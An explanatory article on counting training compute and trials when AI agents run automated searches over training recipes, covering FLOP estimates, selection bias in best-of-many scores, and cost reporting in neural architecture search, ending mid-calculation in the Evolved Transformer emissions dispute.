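# Compute accounting for AI systems that propose their own training changes

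## Training compute and the loop in which an AI proposes changes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Compute accounting means deciding which operations belong in that number and measuring or estimating them. Several rules impose duties when a model's training compute passes a fixed amount, called a compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act. Most of these rules are written for a single large training run designed by people. Some AI systems now propose changes to a model's training, run experiments to test those changes, and keep what works. Hundreds or thousands of small runs may come before the final large one, and counting them can make the total several times larger.

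### Operations, weights and two estimates

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text in pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the weights stay fixed and the computer only calculates outputs. Both use additions and multiplications of numbers in "floating-point" format, so the unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Here FLOP always means a count of operations, while the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed. *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in a computing journal, gives 7 × 10^5 FLOP for the Perceptron of 1958 and an estimate of up to 3 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

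One standard estimate starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains the factor of 6 in the formula. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which finds how each weight contributed to the error, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter. Apertus, an openly documented language model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers' own estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% higher. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula uses the number of active parameters, as in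 the table of model totals in *ÜberWeb* (2026).

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's maximum for the number format in use. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chips reach, and it stays well below 100% because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other processors. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

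Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware estimate. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%, which is wide enough to place Apertus on either side of the EU threshold. Its main run took around 6 million graphics processor (GPU) hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for a chip of the same generation. With that peak, the hardware estimate is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.07 × 10^25 at 50%. The operation count implies a utilisation of about 32%, which puts the run below the threshold. Utilisation can also fall below the usual range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

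Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations where the details are known. A developer can do better by measuring utilisation during the run. *EngGPT2* (2026) measures it for each phase of training, then uses these measurements and the GPU-hours to calculate a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP for regulatory classification. Measured totals can still be incomplete. For example, the 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus exclude failures, downtime and early performance problems.

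### Why rules and forecasts rely on the figure

Nobody can determine a model's capabilities by inspecting its weights, and testing requires a model to test. Training compute is available earlier, because a developer has to plan and pay for it. Work on scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size, data, compute and error, also suggests that training compute is among the best predictors of performance. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends it as a basis for regulation for both reasons. Forecasters use training compute too. Epoch AI, for example, has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

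Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had until then raised training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation. A better training recipe produces a more capable model from the same number of operations, and an automated search is meant to find such recipes. So the more productive the search, the less an outsider can infer about the model from the final run's compute.

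### The loop, step by step

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is the older name for methods that choose a model's architecture or training settings by running and comparing many trials. A trial is one training run made to test a proposed change. In newer systems, a language model decides what to try. The best-known example is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released in March 2026. It has three main files: a preparation file that nobody changes, a plain-text file of instructions that a person writes, and a training file that the AI agent may edit (Karpathy, 2026).

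1. Propose. The agent reads the instructions and the results so far, and picks a change.
2. Implement. It edits the training file, which contains the model's design, the routine that adjusts the weights, and the training procedure.
3. Train a small model. The run lasts five minutes on a single GPU, excluding start-up, whatever the change was.
4. Score it. The single measure is validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better.
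5. Keep or discard. If the score improved, the edit stays. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version.
6. Repeat, at about 12 trials an hour, or around 100 in a night.
7. Scale up. The changes that survived go into a larger model, to see whether they still help there.
8. Final run. The developer trains the model for release with the resulting recipe.

Autoresearch covers the steps from proposal to repetition. A developer would add scaling up and the final run. Scaling up may take several rounds, since Karpathy expects laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and then promote the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales".

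Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* for Fortune, reported that the agent in Karpathy's two-day run carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* says the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours and lists some of the changes, including fixes for a missing multiplier in the attention mechanism and poorly chosen optimiser settings.

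A rough calculation shows why accounting is difficult here. If each of the 700 trials ran for its full five minutes on one GPU, the search took about 58 GPU-hours. The larger model trains on eight GPUs, according to the documentation of *nanochat*, the project autoresearch is derived from, so the improved run takes 8 × 1.8, or about 14 GPU-hours. On these figures, the search used about four times as much compute as the improved run, not counting inference by the agent that wrote the edits. The ratio is only approximate because Kahn gives no chip-hours. One GPU can fit at most 576 five-minute runs into two days, so either some trials stopped early or the search used more than one GPU. The ratio also can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model, whose final run is vastly larger than a five-minute trial.

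*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for research agents, built on Karpathy's testbed, with trials of up to ten minutes. It gives enough detail to count the operations in one trial. The starting program uses 239.08 million FLOP per token and processes 398.98 million tokens, for a total of 9.5 × 10^16 FLOP. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives 1.2 × 10^17, about a quarter too high. A likely reason is that many of a small model's parameters are in a token lookup table, which takes no arithmetic to read. A hundred such trials, the allowance for one search, would use about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold.

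The researchers gave the collected discoveries from the earlier searches to a new search, then trained the resulting model for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, against 2.617 for the reference model after the same number of FLOP. An account limited to the final run would record the same compute for both models.

Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. He answered that neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that searches over network designs, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He is probably right that the two differ greatly in power, but they differ less in compute accounting. In both, most of the compute goes to trials whose weights nobody will use, and the agent's total also includes its language model's inference.

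Other versions of the loop add work at the scoring step. An agent that tries hundreds of edits against one score will eventually find some that improve only that score. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, guard against this with two evaluations. The agent may consult the first freely, but a change becomes part of the current best version only if it also improves the result on the second, which the agent may not use to guide its search. The extra evaluation also uses compute, for inference rather than training.

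### What the system changes, and in which model

A proposing system, the AI that suggests the changes, may target four things. The agent in autoresearch can change the first two, which are the architecture and the training settings. The architecture is the design of the network, including how far back in the text the attention mechanism looks. Training settings include the learning rate, which governs how much the weights change at each update. Testing settings takes a lot of compute at scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a comparison of four learning rates for one late stage of training an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each of the four runs used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours.

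An AI system can also propose changes to the training data. Karpathy's agent is not allowed to do this, although the nanochat leaderboard suggests how much such changes can matter: an entry described as a change of dataset cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a larger gain than the agent's 20 edits achieved together. *LinMix* (2026) describes a method for choosing the mixture of text sources by training swarms of very small models. One swarm of 1,024 models with 100 million parameters each took 1,800 GPU-hours, slightly more than a single run of the project's 4-billion-parameter target model. The reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. People directed that search, but the same search would use the same compute if an AI system directed it.

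The remaining target is the weights themselves, which can be changed by retraining, meaning further training of an existing model instead of starting from scratch. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run (training on rewards for the model's own attempts) for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding about 113,000 GPU-hours, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Humans again made the decision. Retraining raises an accounting problem that the other changes mostly avoid. The new model builds on earlier training, so one can count either the added compute alone or the compute from all of its training. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of any pretrained base model in a model's total and records fine-tuning, a common form of retraining, in a separate column.

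It also matters whose weights or recipe the system is changing. Kahn points out that in autoresearch, a large commercial coding model improves a different, much smaller model rather than itself. Training the large model may have taken far more compute than the whole experiment, but none of that compute went into the small model's weights. If a system retrained its own weights, its earlier training would be part of the resulting model's history. Other cases fall in between. Jin and colleagues cite several systems that rewrite the program around a language model, the code that gives it tools and instructions. Such a system can change its own behaviour without a training run. A system might also improve the recipe for its successor, which starts with new weights but gets its design from the old system.

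Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there. It also reports that on a fixed test of speeding up a small model's training code, Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. In a separate safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment, while people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

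A model's quoted training compute usually covers only the final run, which Epoch AI defines in its study of OpenAI's spending as the run that produced the released version, excluding the experiments that prepared for it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending, though by how much is hard to say. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* similarly projects that a leading company with heavily automated research would use 35% of its compute for experiments and about 20% for actual training runs. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends reporting the final run but acknowledges in a footnote that including earlier experiments and tuning would be more rigorous,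 if harder. When an AI proposes the changes, the agent's inference, the discarded trials, the successful trials, the tests at larger scale and the final run all use compute and all help to produce the model, so anyone reporting under a compute threshold has to decide which of these steps to count.

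## What a trial is and why the number of trials matters

A trial is a training run made to test a proposed change. Totaling the compute behind a model requires counting its trials. The number of trials also affects how far a reader can trust the result. If someone compares ten equally good candidates with a slightly noisy test, the winner will look a little better than it is. With ten thousand such candidates, the winner will look much better than it is.

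Researchers count trials in slightly different units. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) treats one round of training followed by one score on validation data as the basic unit of experimental effort. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) counts one "step" each time an agent runs a task's validation command, and leaves out the language-model calls that produce the idea and edit the code. These units give the same number in a simple loop like autoresearch, where each proposal leads to one full run and one score, but they can differ in the many searches that don't follow this pattern.

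### Hard cases

A job that crashes before its first weight update has trained nothing, so it should not count as a trial. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an agent redesign an image classifier over ten weeks. They report about 150 submitted jobs and classify as substantive the roughly 130 that ran for at least five minutes. That cut-off suits a study whose median run took two and a half hours, but it would suit autoresearch poorly, because a complete trial there takes five minutes. The first weight update works as a cut-off for both. One of the agent's last designs crashed at start-up over an unused parameter, and the agent corrected one line and resubmitted the job, which by this rule makes one proposal, two jobs and one trial.

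A run that fails halfway uses compute and gives the agent information, so it is a trial even though it has no score. Zou and colleagues count steps that end in an error, a timeout or a broken task constraint towards the agent's limit of 100 steps. Between 73% and 89% of steps gave a valid result, depending on the agent.

Runs that stop early are trials too. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes a version of Karpathy's loop in which a program checks each run every 30 seconds during training. The program fits a curve to the training loss, forecasts the final score, and stops the run if the forecast is clearly worse than the best score so far. The paper reports that 54.3% of experiments ended early, after 37.6% of the time budget on average. Counting only completed runs would leave out more than half of these trials and, on those figures, about 31% of the training compute.

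Repeated seeds are harder to count. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights, so the same recipe gives slightly different scores with different seeds. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues allow the seed to be one of the settings searched. A developer who trains one recipe with four seeds and averages the scores has run four trials of one candidate. Keeping the best of the four instead uses the same compute but makes each seed a separate candidate.

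Testing a change again at a larger scale also counts as a new trial, because the result may differ. Safdar and Saadeldin found that turning off label smoothing (training towards targets slightly below full certainty) improved accuracy by 0.13 points on a small image collection, but turning it on improved accuracy by 0.30 points with a larger model and more classes.

Some trials start from weights that were already trained. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses a search for a model that detects collisions in dashcam video. Large pretrained networks turned the video frames into features once, and each trial trained only a smaller network on those features. Each run is one trial, but its compute excludes the pretraining it relied on. It makes more sense to state the pretraining compute once for the whole search, because adding it to every trial would count the same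 operations thousands of times.

A search can also score thousands of candidates with one training run. Some architecture searches train a single large network that contains every candidate design, then score each design with the weights from its part of the network. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, call this weight-sharing. Other searches use a benchmark that stores results from designs trained earlier. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) reports that a search on such a benchmark takes at most five minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 1 to more than 100 GPU-hours on a benchmark that requires training.

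A proposing system may reject ideas without running them. In Li's study, the system generated 42,042 candidate configurations and ran 10,469, setting aside the rest as near-duplicates or low priorities. The other 31,573 are not trials, because they have no scores and so could not be selected because of a lucky score. Generating them still took some inference.

An account therefore needs to count both trials and scored candidates, which are the candidates whose scores competed for selection. The table gives a proposed interpretation of each case. The research papers treat some of these cases differently and leave others open.

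| Event | Trials | Scored candidates | Compute to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job crashes before the first weight update | 0 | 0 | Start-up only |
| Run fails partway | 1 | 0 | Up to the failure |
| Run stops early on a poor forecast | 1 | 1 | Up to the stop |
| Four seeds, scores averaged | 4 | 1 | Four runs |
| Four seeds, best one kept | 4 | 4 | Four runs |
| Run starts from inherited weights | 1 | 1 | The run, plus the earlier training once per search |
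| One shared network, 1,000 designs scored | 1 | 1,000 | One training run and 1,000 evaluations |
| 1,000 stored results looked up | 0 new | 1,000 | Almost none new; the original runs separately |
| Idea rejected without a run | 0 | 0 | Inference of the proposing system |

### What four agent studies counted

A reader can't work out a study's compute from its number of trials, or the number of trials from the compute, as the four agent studies show. The last column gives GPU-hours per trial.

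| Study | Trials | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin | about 130 | about 2,400 | about 18 |
| Li | 10,469 | 3,227 | about 0.3 |
| Jain and colleagues, one night | 101 | about 8 | about 0.08 |
| Zou and colleagues, one agent on one task | 100 steps | about 30 (elapsed hours) | about 0.3 |

Li's search used about a third more GPU-hours than Safdar and Saadeldin's, for 80 times as many trials. GPU time per trial can also vary widely around the average within a single study. Safdar and Saadeldin's longest run took about six days. If it used two GPUs, as jobs in their large-scale phase did, it took as much GPU time as 115 runs of median length. Their cluster mixed several generations of chips, and they report only the total hours, so nobody can convert the figure to FLOP precisely.

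Their agent used the same keep-or-discard loop as autoresearch, testing one change at a time and scoring it by validation accuracy. The team ran it on three increasingly difficult image datasets, first CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 and then ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 27 points, 21.4 of them from the first hypothesis. Of the last 29 hypotheses in the opening phase, the agent accepted six, with an average gain of 0.17 points.

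One accepted change improved accuracy by 0.01 points, which is a single image if the validation set was the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. The agent discarded another gain of 0.01 points, so it did not apply its own rule consistently. On ImageNet, 18 hypotheses produced a total gain of 0.26 points, while the model grew from 22 to 27 million parameters. The team did not repeat every accepted change with new seeds. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge most of these limits, including that they observed one agent on one problem in one long run. Their results are good evidence of how much compute such a search uses, but they do not reliably show which of the small gains were real.

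Li asks whether agents search for architectures or only tune numbers. Two language models, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared a leaderboard and 16 GPUs for 27 days. In each cycle, an agent wrote three to five configurations and an ordinary program expanded the promising ones, for an average of about 25 candidates per cycle. Differences between architectures accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and differences among runs of the same architecture accounted for the rest. But some architectures had many more runs than others, and when Li used ten runs from each, the architecture share fell to 50%.

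Most of that effect comes from the pretrained network that supplied the features. Among runs that used the best one, V-JEPA 2, the choice of the smaller network on top explained only 3.5% of the variation. So the agents did more than adjust numbers, but their most important choice was which existing network to pick from a short menu. They also went beyond the menu by combining features from several networks, and the best combination ranked tenth. The 94% figure shows which choices affected the score, not how inventive the agents were.

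Li's trial count also has problems. Because of faulty data splits, 8,730 experiments were scored on a contaminated test set. For part of the campaign, the code also ignored the requested loss function and pooling method, so some runs didn't test the change recorded for them. Li places 3,003 experiments after the last repair. Added to the 8,730, that makes 11,733, which is more than the total of 10,469, so the groups must overlap or use different definitions. The GPU-hours are also hard to reconcile. At the stated three to ten minutes each, all the experiments would take at most about 1,750 GPU-hours, far below the figure of 3,227.

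AutoResearch-RL is even weaker evidence. Jain and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved an agent's edits and that early stopping gave 35% more experiments per hour, but their formula and inputs give about 52%. The agent completed 101 experiments in a night, only 9% more than the 93 for random search. They report no error bars or repeated seeds. They also describe fine-tuning a Claude model, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, without explaining how they obtained access. The early-stopping figures illustrate how to count runs that are stopped early, but they need independent confirmation.

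FML-bench has the most controlled design of the four. Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same language model, code editor and budget on 18 research tasks. Each agent ran three times on each task, with 100 steps per run, for a total of 324 runs and 32,400 steps. Autoresearch, an agent that keeps a change only if the score improves, reached an average improvement of 0.192 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's measure. The best agent, which uses a much more elaborate tree search, reached 0.193.

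The step count is a poor measure of how much inference an agent uses. Runs of 100 steps averaged between 0.93 and 2.29 million language-model tokens, depending on the agent, and token use had no visible relation to the final improvement. Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor to make the comparison fair, which may have held some agents back. A different step budget might also change the ranking. They also record any result below the baseline as zero, so even changes that do nothing would show a small positive average, because chance losses would no longer offset chance gains.

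### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that every candidate is exactly as good as the current model, and that each score is the true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Write F(v) for the probability that one score is at most v. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n scores are at most v is F(v) multiplied by itself n times:

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)^n

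For noise that follows the normal bell curve, the expected best score is then

E[best of n] = true quality + σ × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Independent trials | m(n) | Expected apparent gain | Chance that the best looks at least 1 point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | 21% |
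| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 points | almost 100% |

None of these gains are real. A gain of one point would be fairly good evidence after a single trial, but after 100 trials we should expect it from noise alone. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell whether it came from one trial or 100.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that each candidate's validation score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate of its quality. The winner's score has selection bias because the developer used the same scores to choose the winner, and a high score partly reflects good luck.

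Real candidates differ in quality, so a winner usually combines some true improvement with some luck. Luck hardly matters when the true differences are large, as with the 21-point gain from the first hypothesis in Safdar and Saadeldin's study, but it matters a great deal for the many later gains of a few hundredths of a point.

The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of trials. In the example, counting 150 trials instead of 130 changes the expected gain by less than 0.03 points. A trial count of the right order of magnitude is therefore enough to judge a score, and the hard cases matter much less than they do for a compute total.

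How a developer uses repeated runs can matter more. If each of 400 runs in the same example is a separate candidate, the best looks about 1.48 points better by chance. If the developer tests 100 candidates with four seeds each and compares the averages, the noise in each average falls to 0.25 points and the best looks only about 0.63 points better. Both searches use the same compute and the same number of runs, so a report that gave only those figures would not show the difference.

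### Estimating the effect of the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues propose that researchers report the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials they ran. Their method needs no further training. It replaces the unknown F with the fraction of observed scores at or below each value:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and the bracket is the estimated probability that v is the best of n.

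Suppose five trials scored 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. For n = 2, the formula gives them weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best of two is 72.8. Repeating this for each n produces a curve that shows how much of the result comes from the size of the search.

Which of two models performs better can depend on the number of trials. *Show Your Work* found that logistic regression was expected to beat a neural network at classifying sentence sentiment with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network did better with more. In another case, the curve suggested that an earlier paper's results had taken about 18 GPU-days of unreported tuning. None of 50 papers drawn at random from a 2018 conference reported every item the paper recommends. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than the one actually run.

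*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimator is too low on average whenever n is greater than 1 and the scores vary. The formula in effect draws scores with replacement, so it can waste a draw on a trial it has already drawn. The paper's alternative averages the best score over every set of n different trials. In the example with five scores, it gives 73.0 for n = 2 instead of 72.8. For n = 5, it gives 74, the best score observed, instead of 73.6.

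The error can change a conclusion. In one simulation with 25 trials, the original estimator ranked the worse of two text classifiers first for budgets of 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also tested a common way of computing an interval around the expected best by resampling the observed scores many times. By n = 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time, because the observed scores rarely include the extreme values on which the maximum depends.

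Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, which compares three estimators. The unbiased one varied most from sample to sample, and the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better. The criticism of the original formula is correct, but removing the bias does not necessarily make comparisons more reliable. For an account of a search, the choice of estimator matters less than having the scores of all the trials, including the discarded ones, because all three estimators need them.

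This downward bias is different from selection bias, which goes the other way. Tang and colleagues' alternative correctly estimates the expected best *validation score*, but that score still overstates the winner's true quality. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that for most problems of interest, no estimator of the best candidate's true quality is unbiased in every case. When the claim is that a candidate beat a baseline, the paper favours an estimator that doesn't overestimate on average, because a result above the baseline then deserves more confidence.

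### When each trial depends on the last

The formulas above assume independent trials from the same distribution, which random search provides. An agent uses earlier results to choose the next change, so its hundredth proposal comes from a different distribution than its first. Treating the scores as interchangeable would ignore what the agent learned from earlier trials. *Show Your Work* therefore separates adaptive search from the random search that its estimator covers, and describes manual search as the least reproducible kind because different people make different decisions.

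Adaptive search can inflate a score less than the formula for independent trials predicts. Many of an agent's proposals are small variations on one design, so their errors tend to be correlated, and 100 of them are less likely to produce an unusually high score by luck than 100 independent trials.

An agent that builds on its earlier edits can inflate the validation score more than one that starts every trial from the same model, because its chance gains accumulate. Some of the noise in the score comes from the random seed and changes with each run. Some comes from the particular examples in the validation set, and a design that happens to suit those examples keeps that advantage when the agent builds on it. Suppose each edit has no effect on true quality but moves the validation score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best of 100 independent edits to the original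 model would look better by about 0.25 points. If an agent instead makes the edits in sequence and keeps every one that raises the score, the score rises by about 0.04 points per edit on average, or 4 points after 100. A real search would gain less, because a validation set allows only a limited gain by chance.

AutoResearch-RL includes a theorem that its loop converges to the best achievable score. The proof assumes that each experiment is an independent draw, although the agent is meant to learn from earlier ones. It also relies on the best score so far never getting worse, which is true of any search, even one in which all the candidates are equally good and only the noise varies.

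A held-out test solves much of the problem. The developer sets aside data that the search never uses, chooses the winner on the validation set, and scores it once on the held-out data. In the earlier example, the best of 100 candidates looks better by 1.25 points during the search. Its expected gain on a fresh test is zero, though a single test with the same noise could still be off by half a point. FML-bench follows this procedure, and the agents never see the test results. The average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, compared with average improvements of 0.13 to 0.19. The gap is an absolute difference, so it can't all be selection bias, but it is large enough to matter when two agents differ by 0.001.

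A held-out test corrects inflated scores only while it stays out of the search. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* stresses that a test set used to choose between models has become a validation set, whatever it is called. This applies to the two-stage method of Jin and colleagues, in which a change must pass a held-out evaluation before it joins the current best version. The evaluation blocks many false gains. But if ten equally good candidates reach it and the system keeps the highest scorer, that candidate's held-out score will still be about 0.77 points too high in the running example. A final claim needs another test that has not been used to select candidates.

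Li's study split its 1,500 videos 80/10/10, which left only about 150 for validation, and the agents compared thousands of configurations. The rankings on validation and test data agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.71. The 8,730 contaminated scores are a different problem, because a held-out test can't correct for selection if it isn't separate from the training data. A held-out test gives a better estimate of the winner's quality, but it doesn't reduce the compute already used in the search, which includes the discarded trials.

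### Random search with the same budget

A fair baseline for an intelligent search is a random search with the same budget. If both run the same number of trials with the same noise, luck inflates their best scores by a similar amount, so it largely cancels out when the scores are compared. An agent that gets 100 trials when the baseline gets 10 gains 0.48 points in the running example, even if it proposes nothing useful.

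*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two baselines. Random sampling returns one randomly chosen design without comparing it to others, so the search uses almost no compute. Random search draws many designs, evaluates each, and keeps the best. It should run for as long as the method under comparison and evaluate candidates in the same way.

These baselines have matched or beaten more elaborate methods. Li and Talwalkar found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading architecture search method, on a language task and an image task. Random search with weight-sharing did better still. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) found that even random sampling was highly competitive, and proposed measuring a search by its improvement over the average random design. When people have already built a good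 set of designs to choose from, almost any choice will perform well, and less of the result is due to the search. The compute used by the published searches behind these comparisons should be counted under automated machine learning as a whole.

The evidence for agents is more limited. In AutoResearch-RL, the human baseline was run once and scored 2.847 bits per byte (lower is better). Random search reached 2.791 and the trained agent 2.681, so random search alone achieved about a third of the agent's improvement. Without repeated runs, the size of the agent's remaining advantage is uncertain.

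Li trained 172 random configurations as a baseline. After 50 trials, the best had an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks collisions above other clips) of 0.965, against 0.985 for the agents. After 100 trials, the random search had reached 0.975 and the agents were still at 0.985. Li concludes that the agents concentrated on better regions of the design space. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the agents because their trials are counted from the last software repair, when the campaign had already run more than 7,000 experiments, while the random search had no earlier experiments. Li also gives 0.9245 as the best average precision of the whole campaign, without explaining why the comparison uses higher values.

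Two searches with the same number of trials can also use different amounts of compute. An agent that designs larger models may use more operations per trial than a random search, and early stopping lets a search fit more trials into the same GPU-hours. The agent's inference also uses compute, which random search almost entirely avoids. Safdar and Saadeldin did not log their agent's inference but estimate that it used tens of millions of tokens. Comparing the agent and random search at an equal number of trials shows whether the agent makes better proposals. Testing whether the agent makes better use of compute would also require giving the random search extra trials that use as much compute as the agent's inference.

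## Total search cost in automated machine learning

Researchers in neural architecture search had to account for search compute years before language-model agents began proposing training changes. The first search systems trained thousands of networks to find one design. The compute reported for later systems was far lower, partly because they were more efficient and partly because the reported figures left out some of the computation.

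### How the reported cost fell

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le (2017) trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. Their system built and trained each described network, then used its validation accuracy as the controller's reward. Esteban Real and colleagues instead used evolution to find AmoebaNet, an image classifier. They kept a population of trained networks and repeatedly copied a good one with a small random change, trained the copy, and removed the oldest network. Both searches trained thousands of networks. Papers reported the cost in GPU-days, the number of GPUs multiplied by the days they ran. This figure covered most of the compute as long as every candidate had its own training run.

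Weight-sharing lets all the candidates use the weights of one large network. Two methods that use it, ENAS, by Hieu Pham and colleagues (2018), and DARTS, by Hanxiao Liu and colleagues, cut the quoted GPU-days by orders of magnitude. In ENAS, a controller still picks the candidates. DARTS runs every possible operation at each position in the network at once, so it has no separate candidates during the search. It gives each operation a strength and adjusts the strengths by gradient descent, the same method that trains the weights. The strongest operations form the final design.

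The quoted figure often covered only one run of the search, but getting a usable model takes more compute than that. A search can end in a different design each time, so researchers may run it several times and pick the best result. They also have to train the chosen design from scratch, because its weights in the shared network had to serve many other designs. The search method also has its own settings, and *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* notes that for DARTS, these can make the difference between a leading result and a useless design.

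Suppose one run of a search takes 1 GPU-day. A team first runs it eight times to tune the method, then four times with different seeds. It spends a quarter of a GPU-day checking each of the four resulting designs and 1.5 GPU-days training the best one. The total is 14.5 GPU-days, although the team could truthfully report that its search takes 1 GPU-day.

### The checklist

Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter wrote *Best Practices* because they kept finding results that nobody could reproduce or compare. Five of its 14 practices concern compute use.

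| Practice | What researchers should do | What it adds to the account |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Same evaluation protocol | Treat choosing among candidates on validation data as part of the search | The time spent scoring candidates, sometimes thousands of them |
| 7. Performance against compute | Give the best design found at each point in the search | How much of the result the later compute produced |
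| 12. Tuning of the method | Report the method's settings and how they were found | The searches run to find those settings, when a new dataset needs them |
| 13. End-to-end resources | Report each phase and the total | Repeated searches and the validation phase |
| 14. Experimental details | Name the hardware and software versions | The means to compare one team's GPU-days with another's |

Practice 13 comes with a formula. If a method runs k searches and then validates the k designs they return, its cost is

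k × (T_search + T_valid)

when the goal is only to identify a design, and

k × (T_search + T_valid) + T_final

when the goal is a trained model. In the example above, the first formula gives 5 GPU-days and the second gives 6.5. Practice 12 accounts for the other eight. Lindauer and Hutter observe that most of the literature uses the first version, which leaves out the final run altogether.

Even a team that followed all 14 practices would leave some compute unreported. On CIFAR-10, changes to the training procedure, such as stronger data augmentation and longer training, together added 3 points of test accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1 point. Finding those training changes took experiments. The checklist includes releasing the code for the training procedure, but not reporting the compute used to develop the procedure.

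### The Evolved Transformer dispute

The best-documented dispute about the resources a search uses concerns the Evolved Transformer, a translation model that David So and colleagues at Google found by evolutionary search. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

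So and colleagues had reported 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues multiplied this by the published time per step for the large version of the standard Transformer, which took 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight GPUs:

979,000,000 × 84 ÷ 300,000 = 274,120 hours on eight GPUs

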